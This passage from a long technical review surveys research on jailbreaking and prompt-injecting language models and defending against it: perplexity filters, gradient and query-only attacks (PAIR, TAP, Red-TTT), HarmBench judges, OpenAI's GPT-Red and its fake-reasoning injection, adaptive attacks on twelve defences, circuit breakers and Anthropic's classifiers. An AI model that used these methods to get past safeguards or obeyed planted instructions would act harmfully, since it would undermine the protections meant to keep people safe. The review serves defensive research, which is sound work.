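−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise per token. Suppose a request has 20 tokens to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 each. Its log perplexity is 2.3. Adding a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each raises the average to about 5.8, which a filter can easily detect. If the attacker also adds 380 tokens of ordinary text, the average drops back to 2.6. A better filter therefore checks short windows of text separately.

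*Baseline Defenses* tested both kinds of filter on prompts with adversarial suffixes. It set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. Across five models, at most 1% of the attacks passed the simple filter, and none passed the filter that used ten-token windows.

An attacker who knows about the filter can make the search favour probable text as well:

L = (1 − α)·L_target + α·L_perplexity.

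With α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the simple filter and about 20% passed the windowed one. But the search couldn't satisfy both aims, and at any larger α the attack did no better than the plain request. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Attackers have generally found it easy to fool an image classifier and a detector together. In text, the search available in 2023 was too weak for that, so these results are better evidence of the search's limits than of the filter's strength.

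The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, far too many for a company to reject outright. *Baseline Defenses* suggests using it to select prompts for further checks. The filter offers no protection against a jailbreak written in fluent English.

### Do the suffixes work on newer models?

Some newer open models resist the attack even when the attacker has their weights. Using the original settings, *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a success rate of 77% on a Mistral model but only 5% on Llama-3-8B, and attributes the low rate to Meta's safety training. An attacker who can't find a suffix that works on the open model has none to transfer to a commercial chatbot. A failed search doesn't prove that no suffix exists, though, as the failed attacks on Vicuna in June 2023 showed.

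In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted greedy coordinate gradient to indirect prompt injection, placing optimised tokens before and after an instruction hidden in an email or document. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the attack made the agent carry out the instruction in 24.1% of attempts. Attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, a closed model.

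This result isn't directly comparable with the 2023 test, because getting an agent to call the right tool with the right details is harder than getting a chatbot to give an agreeable reply. A model with four billion weights is also a poor stand-in for GPT-5, and an attacker might do better by first distilling a larger open model on GPT-5's harmless answers. Still, this result and those on open models suggest that suffixes built on an ordinary open model would now break leading chatbots far less often than in 2023. However, when Hofer and colleagues used an automated method that queried GPT-5 itself and needed no gradients, about 5% of attempts succeeded.

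## How do attacks work when the attacker can only send queries?

The automated method that succeeded in about 5% of Hofer and colleagues' attempts on GPT-5 made no use of the model's weights. Attacks of this kind repeat four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Send them to the target model and score its replies.
3. Select the candidates worth keeping.
4. Update whatever produces the next candidates.

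Nasr and colleagues call this the "PSSU" loop and say it underlies most adaptive attacks. Greedy coordinate gradient follows it too, using the gradient to propose swaps and the loss to score them. An attacker without the weights has to find candidates another way and score them from the model's replies, which carry less information than the loss. The loss falls slightly whenever a suffix makes agreement slightly more likely, but two refusals can read the same even if one prompt came much closer to working.

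Nasr and colleagues still generally recommend searching over text directly, because they find gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

Query-only attacks differ mainly in how they produce the next prompts to try. Repeated sampling draws more prompts from the same source without using earlier results. Random search makes a random change to a prompt and keeps it if the score improves. An evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, combines and alters the best of them, and discards the rest. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) credits Lapid and colleagues with an early evolutionary attack, in effect a query-only version of greedy coordinate gradient. That attack produced unreadable text, which a filter can probably block easily. Nasr and colleagues built an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the alterations, so the prompts stay readable.

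### A language model as the attacker

In October 2023, Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR uses a second language model, the attacker, to write all the prompts. The program gives the attacker a forbidden request and one of three approaches: logical argument, appeal to authority or role play. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge program classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. If it isn't one, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacker, which generates an assessment of its progress and another prompt. The attacker's context includes the full history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt as a new conversation.

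For each request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges with at most three attempts in each, or up to 90 queries in total. They had found that many short exchanges worked better than a few long ones. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and the test set had 100 harmful requests.

| Target | Requests broken | Queries per success | Queries per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
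| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10 | about 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 24 | about 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 | about 120 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 | about 120 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 14 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The paper's count of queries per success covers only requests where PAIR succeeded. The last column adds 90 queries for each request where it failed. A successful attack on GPT-4 takes about twenty queries, but an attacker who doesn't know in advance which requests will work needs about five times as many per success.

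Chao and colleagues also ran greedy coordinate gradient, which succeeded on 56% of the requests with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2, using about 256,000 evaluations per request. Zou and colleagues had reported 99% with Vicuna and 56% with Llama-2 for individual requests, but the two tests used different requests and different versions of Vicuna, and Chao and colleagues used a stricter judge. Comparing query counts is also a little unfair to greedy coordinate gradient, because its evaluations run on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no company can count or block them.

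PAIR's prompts are in ordinary language. Those that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for gradient-built suffixes. On GPT-3.5, the suffixes did slightly better, working 57% of the time compared with 52% for PAIR's prompts, which fits the idea that Vicuna is a rough copy of ChatGPT.

TAP, which Mehrotra and colleagues published in December 2023, arranges the same kind of rewriting as a tree. The attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, and the program continues from the highest-scoring ones and abandons the others. This uses fewer queries on prompts that are unlikely to work, provided that the scores identify them reliably.

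### HarmBench and the problem of the judge

By early 2024 there were many automated attacks but no agreed way to compare them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation procedures in the literature. Researchers had also not standardised the length of the replies they scored. When they scored replies by looking for refusal phrases, length alone could change the success rate by up to 30%, presumably because a longer reply has more room for such a phrase.

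HarmBench, whose authors include Andy Zou, is a shared set of 510 harmful behaviours with a fixed testing procedure. It contains 200 plain requests like those in AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 with supporting context and 110 with an image. The context makes the answers harder to find elsewhere. Using a search engine, one of the researchers found answers to 10 of 20 AdvBench requests but to none of 20 contextual requests from HarmBench.

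In HarmBench, replies run to 512 tokens, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B judges all of them except those involving copyrighted text. A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the code or instructions are wrong. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its competence. As a result, the success rate doesn't measure how much a reply would help a criminal.

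HarmBench ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones, contrary to what earlier research suggested. The differences between families were large, so training methods and data probably matter much more than size.

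All these results depend on which judge decides whether a reply is a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority opinion.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 contest | 81% | 11% | 30% |
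| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

The PAIR experiments used Llama Guard to judge whether replies were jailbreaks because it seldom counts a harmless reply as one and because anyone can rerun an open model. Since Llama Guard missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks, PAIR's true success rates were probably higher than reported.

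Wrongly accepting harmless replies could have distorted the results much more, because each request drew 90 replies. If Llama Guard had accepted 7% of harmless replies at random, PAIR would have seemed to break nearly every request on every model. But it accepted none of the roughly 9,000 replies from Claude 2.1, so it evidently classifies plain refusals correctly, and its mistakes must be concentrated among less clear-cut replies.

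A judge's errors matter more when its score also guides the search, because the search will find whatever the judge accepts, harmful or not. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Mazeika and colleagues tried to make their judge harder to fool by testing it on awkward cases, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), their judge agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does.

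### Attackers that learn during the attack

So many jailbreaks are now public that an attacker may not need to invent one. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked whether a program could learn which of 70 known jailbreaks to use on a given model. They treated this as a bandit problem, the kind a gambler faces when choosing between slot machines. In a typical version, the program starts with every jailbreak equally likely to be chosen, picks one at random for each request, and raises the probability of choosing those that work. Testing 100 jailbreaks on each of 1,000 requests would take 100,000 queries, while the bandit program would need about 1,000.

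The attack's average success rate across 15 open models was as high as 97%, as scored by a judge that was about 95% accurate. An attacker needs little expertise, but the program was trained on 9,036 harmful requests, and a company would have many chances to notice a customer who sent even a fraction of them. Shukla and colleagues left closed models out of the main test because of the cost.

A bandit program can only choose among existing jailbreaks. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed how to train the prompt-writing model during the attack. PAIR's attacker has fixed weights, so it can learn from earlier attempts only by rereading them. Red-TTT adds a small set of extra weights to the attacker and adjusts them after every round. For each request, it runs 15 rounds of eight prompts, 120 in all, and then resets the extra weights.

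A score of success or failure would be useless in a round where every prompt fails, so Red-TTT gives partial credit:

r = ρ·d + 2p + 0.3e.

Here p is the HarmBench judge's confidence that the reply does what the request asks, d measures how specific and convincing the reply is, and e gives a little credit for engaging with the request at all. The factor ρ reduces the credit for d if the prompt has drifted away from the original request. The program then turns the rewards of the n prompts in the round into weights:

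Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ)/Σⱼexp(βrⱼ) − 1/n,

and takes one gradient step to reduce

L = −Σ Aᵢ log π(aᵢ),

where π(aᵢ) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt aᵢ. The step makes prompts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four prompts earn 0, 0, 2 and 3, and β = 1. Their weights are −0.22, −0.22, 0.00 and +0.43, so training reinforces only the best one. A more usual rule, which subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, would also reinforce the prompt that earned 2. Concentrating on the best prompt makes sense here because an attacker needs only one success. Red-TTT raises β from round to round, so the training becomes more selective, and it also reuses the best prompts from earlier rounds.

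Hu and colleagues tested this on 200 HarmBench requests, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker. The results in the table are averages over three ways of starting the attack. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of 120 prompts.

| Target | Single attempt | PAIR | TAP | 120 samples, no learning | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
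| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

On average, learning raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. It helped in all twelve combinations of target and starting method, by 9 to 23 percentage points. It also broke between 23% and 69% of the requests that sampling alone had failed to break. In one combination, sampling without learning needed about 17 times as many prompts to do as well.

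The attacker's reward came from the HarmBench judge, which also helped decide whether an attack had succeeded, so some of the gain could have come from fooling the judge. Hu and colleagues rescored part of the results with an independent judge, and Red-TTT kept its lead. However, Red-TTT is sensitive to changes in its components. On Llama-3-8B, with the simplest starting method, it scored 66%, but changing a single component usually lowered this to about 46–56%, close to the 49% for sampling alone. The budget also counts only prompts, not the computation used for training.

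The results for PAIR and TAP seem too low to reflect fairly what either method can do. On Llama-3-8B, TAP did no better with 120 prompts than a single attempt did, probably because such a small attacker model can't make much use of a long record of its failures.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, and announced it in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Eric Wallace, one of the paper's lead authors, also led the 2019 work on universal triggers. GPT-Red mainly uses indirect and direct prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions. Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker, called Shade.

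GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that the attacker and the models defending against it trained together. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The program picks an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plant text, such as an email or a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data elsewhere.
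3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it as often as its budget allows.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version, and the program checks that it changes only what a real attacker could change.
5. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place.
6. The program rewards each side and updates both.

GPT-Red earns a reward only if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the task. If it didn't have to finish the task, it could score well by refusing to do anything. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it.

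In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses forced it to look for attacks that would work on each one.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call this training run the largest published safety run of its kind, but they don't give a figure for the computation.

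They also found that an attacker that revises its drafts after each test succeeds more often than one that sends the same number of independent attempts. PAIR and TAP gave the opposite result in Hu and colleagues' test, but OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, was probably a far more capable model. It may also have had more to learn from, because it sometimes gets the defender's full record of its work and the probabilities of its tokens as well as the reply. An outsider attacking a commercial product would not normally have that record or those probabilities.

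### Was GPT-Red better than people?

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a test of GPT-Red on an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The two percentages probably measure slightly different things. Wallace and colleagues say they took scenarios containing attacks by contest participants and had GPT-Red replace each attack with a new one. The 13% therefore seems to be the success rate of single recorded attacks, not the share of scenarios that people could break with repeated tries. GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. GPT-5.5, without any special training, did about as well as the people when it couldn't test its attacks. It improved considerably when it could, and GPT-Red did better still. Much of the gap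 between 13% and 84% may therefore come from being able to test attacks on the target.

Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, since people may think of kinds of attack that it doesn't try. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) adds that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several turns of conversation or are hidden in images.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that an attack developed on a simulation can work on the real system.

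### The fake-reasoning attack

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a "novel class" of attack, which the company calls fake chain-of-thought. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker plants text that imitates this reasoning, and the model may then treat the planted conclusion as one it has already reached and checked.

After MIT Technology Review published its story, a second group told the magazine it had developed a very similar attack around the same time. The group had used it in a winning entry to a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the group first wrote about theirs. It also added a footnote to its paper acknowledging the group and describing the attack as "independently novel" at the time of discovery.

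However, participants in a contest that ended in April 2025 had used this strategy before either group. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which appeared that July, lists "Faux Reasoning" among the most common strategies in the contest. Participants inserted text that imitated the model's internal reasoning and contained made-up justifications for the forbidden action. It worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in the contest. OpenAI was one of the contest's sponsors, and the GPT-Red paper cites the contest paper as related work.

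OpenAI has not said when GPT-Red first produced the attack, so it is just possible that it did so before the contest. If it did not, the basic idea was already public, and GPT-Red at most rediscovered it and developed new variants. A program that can rediscover expert attackers' methods by itself is still useful to a company testing its models, but rediscovery is weaker evidence that the program will find attacks no person has thought of.

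### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material. Mazeika and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale in 2024. Greedy coordinate gradient took 20 minutes to build one attack, too long to start afresh at each training step, so the team kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved a few of them at a time as the model changed. Greedy coordinate gradient then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. Protection against PAIR and TAP improved less, because their prompts didn't resemble those in the training pool.

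GPT-Red's attacks are more varied. Wallace and colleagues included them in the reinforcement-learning stage of GPT-5.6. They had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, or since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. From one large set of attacks, they trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

GPT-5.6 is much harder to attack than its predecessors in all of OpenAI's tests. Fake-reasoning attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol. In the copied contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

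GPT-5.6 was less resistant in the harder tests, which used strong attacks and unfamiliar types of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, depending on the test, though some of the failures may be scoring errors. MIT Technology Review reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked just under 23% of the time, compared with more than 90% on GPT-5. The contest tests also did not include the additional protections around OpenAI's products, so real attackers might succeed less often.

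OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and no one else can repeat them because it keeps GPT-Red private. Most of the tests also use attacks from the same program that supplied the training material, and a model can learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming equally resistant to others. GPT-5.6 withstood every human-written attack in the contest data except one that the scoring program had misjudged, but people wrote those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

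## Do defences hold against an attacker who adapts to them?

Developers have usually tested defences for language models against attacks that already existed, as OpenAI did with the contest data. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers commonly reuse a fixed collection of known jailbreaks or injections, or run a general attack such as greedy coordinate gradient without adjusting it to the defence. Work on image classifiers had shown years earlier that a defence can pass such tests and still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

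### Training, filters and instructions

Most of these defences are of three kinds. The first is to train the model itself, changing its weights so that it is less likely to write a harmful reply or obey a planted instruction. The trained model costs no more to run than before.

Filtering leaves the model unchanged and adds a second, usually smaller, model that reads the prompt, the reply or both and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. This takes extra computation, and a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, are a simple example.

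The easiest defence is to add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special tokens and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material to remind the model of it. Both depend on the model following the right instructions, which a prompt injection disrupts.

### Circuit breakers

An attacker who gets past a model's refusal often gets the rest of the answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues tried to interrupt the model while it was writing a harmful answer. The group, from Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, included Kolter and Fredrikson. They reasoned that countless prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model's internal activations while writing it should be much the same for all of them.

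The method uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the requests from this set, because a request would have put the model into a refusing state. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, extra examples of correct refusals.

Let rep₀(x) be the original model's activations on text x, and rep(x) those of the model in training. On a harmful text xₛ, the rerouting loss is

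Lₛ = max(0, cos(rep₀(xₛ), rep(xₛ))), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The models are identical when training begins, so the loss starts at 1. If the original activations were (3, 4), training could reduce the loss to zero by turning them to (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Taking the maximum with zero stops training from turning them further, towards the opposite direction.

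On an ordinary text xᵣ, the retain loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

Lᵣ = ‖rep₀(xᵣ) − rep(xᵣ)‖₂.

At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T)·Lₛ + α(t/2T)·Lᵣ.

Training starts with only the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses counting equally. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained a small set of added weights. When the finished model starts to write a harmful answer, its activations shift away from their usual pattern, and the answer stops or becomes incoherent.

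The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests as first reported. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. In an embedding attack, the attacker optimises the token embeddings directly. The adversarially trained model is the one Mazeika and colleagues trained on a pool of greedy coordinate gradient attacks.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
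|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Adversarial training again gave little protection against PAIR. Circuit breakers, which are not trained on any particular attack, reduced attack success in every row. They also reduced harmful replies to altered images and agents' harmful tool use by more than 80%.

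Zou and colleagues report almost no loss of ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53, compared with 6.00 after adversarial training. But false refusals on a sample of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. The tests also covered only single-turn conversations.

The embedding result was the most surprising, because image attacks with no limit on the size of the change normally succeed every time. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the embedding attack with a different optimiser and a more sensible starting text (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). The success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. When they also generated 20 replies during each search and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, the rate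 reached 100% on both models. This last step changes how success is counted as well as the attack itself, but the first two changes alone refute the original figures.

Schwinn and Geisler interpreted this result cautiously, because their attack also broke three ordinary models every time and customers of a closed chatbot cannot feed it raw numbers in place of text. So in mid-2024 it was still possible that circuit breakers would hold against attackers limited to text.

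### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers and eleven other defences. They drew on four kinds of attack: gradient methods, an evolutionary search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and human attackers. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team picked the automated attack it thought most likely to work.

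The table gives the strongest automated result against each defence. Besides the usual three kinds, it includes two defences that rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that happen anyway.

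| Kind | Defence | Meant to stop | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Search | above 95% |
| Instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Search | above 95% |
| Instructions | RPO | Jailbreaks | Learned | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Learned | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | Learned | 100% |
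| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Prompt injection | Search | above 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Search | above 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | Search | above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Learned | every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | Prompt injection | Search | 95% |

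Several of these defences had looked almost perfect in tests that didn't adapt to them. On a standard set of fixed injections, attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks on it. Adaptive attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge.

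The success rates in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the team kept each defence's own benchmark and measure of success. The search against the filters also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, and a commercial product might not reveal the score. Among the filters, PIGuard let the fewest attacks through, but they still got past it more than half the time.

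On a subset of scenarios that both the automated search and the human participants attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in all of them. The participants' result combines the efforts of a crowd, so a typical participant may not have done better than the program. Still, a developer who runs only automated attacks will miss weaknesses that somebody can find.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the training defences to that of early adversarial training for images. They think only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model has given meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack it generates. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red as a training partner follows that principle. None of the twelve defences works by designing the software that surrounds an agent so that outside data can't act as instructions.

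### Is an unlimited attacker a fair test?

Assuming that an attacker has nearly unlimited computing power sets a severe standard for a product whose attackers are mostly casual or in a hurry. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A company needs to know how many attackers a defence stops and how much work the rest must do to get past it.

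Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who survey 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, argue that a defence should get credit only for the protection it adds beyond the model's own safety training. In their experiments on two small open models, that added protection varied widely with the model and the attack, and some defences also led to more refusals, worse answers or slower responses.

A company may also care about some harms much more than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice building such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many stages and couldn't check them, so a jailbreak that works on one question in three is of limited use. The researchers therefore try to prevent universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on the great majority of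 questions in the field.

Their simplified model gives an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project had ten steps and each needed such an answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker doesn't try again. Neither assumption is very realistic, but the example shows why a partial failure of the defence needn't be a disaster.

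Making attacks harder to find also has limits as a defence. An attacker may spend 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak, but anyone else can then copy it in a minute. The extra work protects the public only if the finder keeps it secret or the company notices and fixes the weakness quickly.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's filters start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as help with scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each kind. Other programs translate and paraphrase them or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the filters on the result. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

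One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the reply as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test the system, and about 183 actively took part. It told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even when all of that person's reports were combined.

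That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, and no human testers in the study attacked the one with the low refusal rate.

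A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new design therefore has an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

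To reduce the cost, the final version first uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on activations the guarded model has already computed. Zou and colleagues had tried probes in 2024 and found a small neural version almost as effective as circuit breakers. Anthropic's probe gives each token the score

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ contains the model's activations at that token, and W and b are learned numbers. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger the alarm. It then gives the most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Otherwise, the probe would learn to suspect every harmless opening that happened to precede something dangerous.

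A probe on a 27-billion-weight open model needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate four-billion-weight classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic, Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combined both scores to make its decision.

The table compares four stages of this work. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

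| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. Cunningham and colleagues advertise a 40-fold reduction, which compares the final system with the computationally intensive exchange classifier. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The final system also refuses only about one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably justified.

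The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. People found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and at the previous generation's rate, 3.7. Even at the previous generation's rate, chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer designs do look better than the old one, with eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. But even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards along the way.

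Participants in the bounty programme spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The earlier two-stage system had passed the same test, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Another Anthropic paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues had published earlier that year. The attack uses only queries to search for text that gets a request past the classifier. On 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% of the resulting exchanges passed the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed, depending on which of three Claude models it guarded. The model itself may have refused in some of these exchanges. Still, Anthropic has no reason to exaggerate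 the failure of its own safeguard, and most of the other 27 jailbreaks in the study hardly ever got through.

Anthropic's filters therefore stop nearly everyone who attacks by hand, with little disruption to ordinary customers, but they don't stop a skilled team using an automated search. Such a search has to send many queries, so a company that also watches for suspicious accounts would have another chance to stop it.

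### Training a model to see through the disguise

Some newer training methods were tested against an adaptive attacker in their first evaluations. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) takes a method that Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025 and applies it to models that write out their reasoning. While circuit breakers push harmful activations away from their usual direction, activation consistency training moves the activations for a disguised request closer to those for the plain version, which the model has already learned to refuse.

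Each training example pairs a plain request with a jailbreak version of it. The loss is

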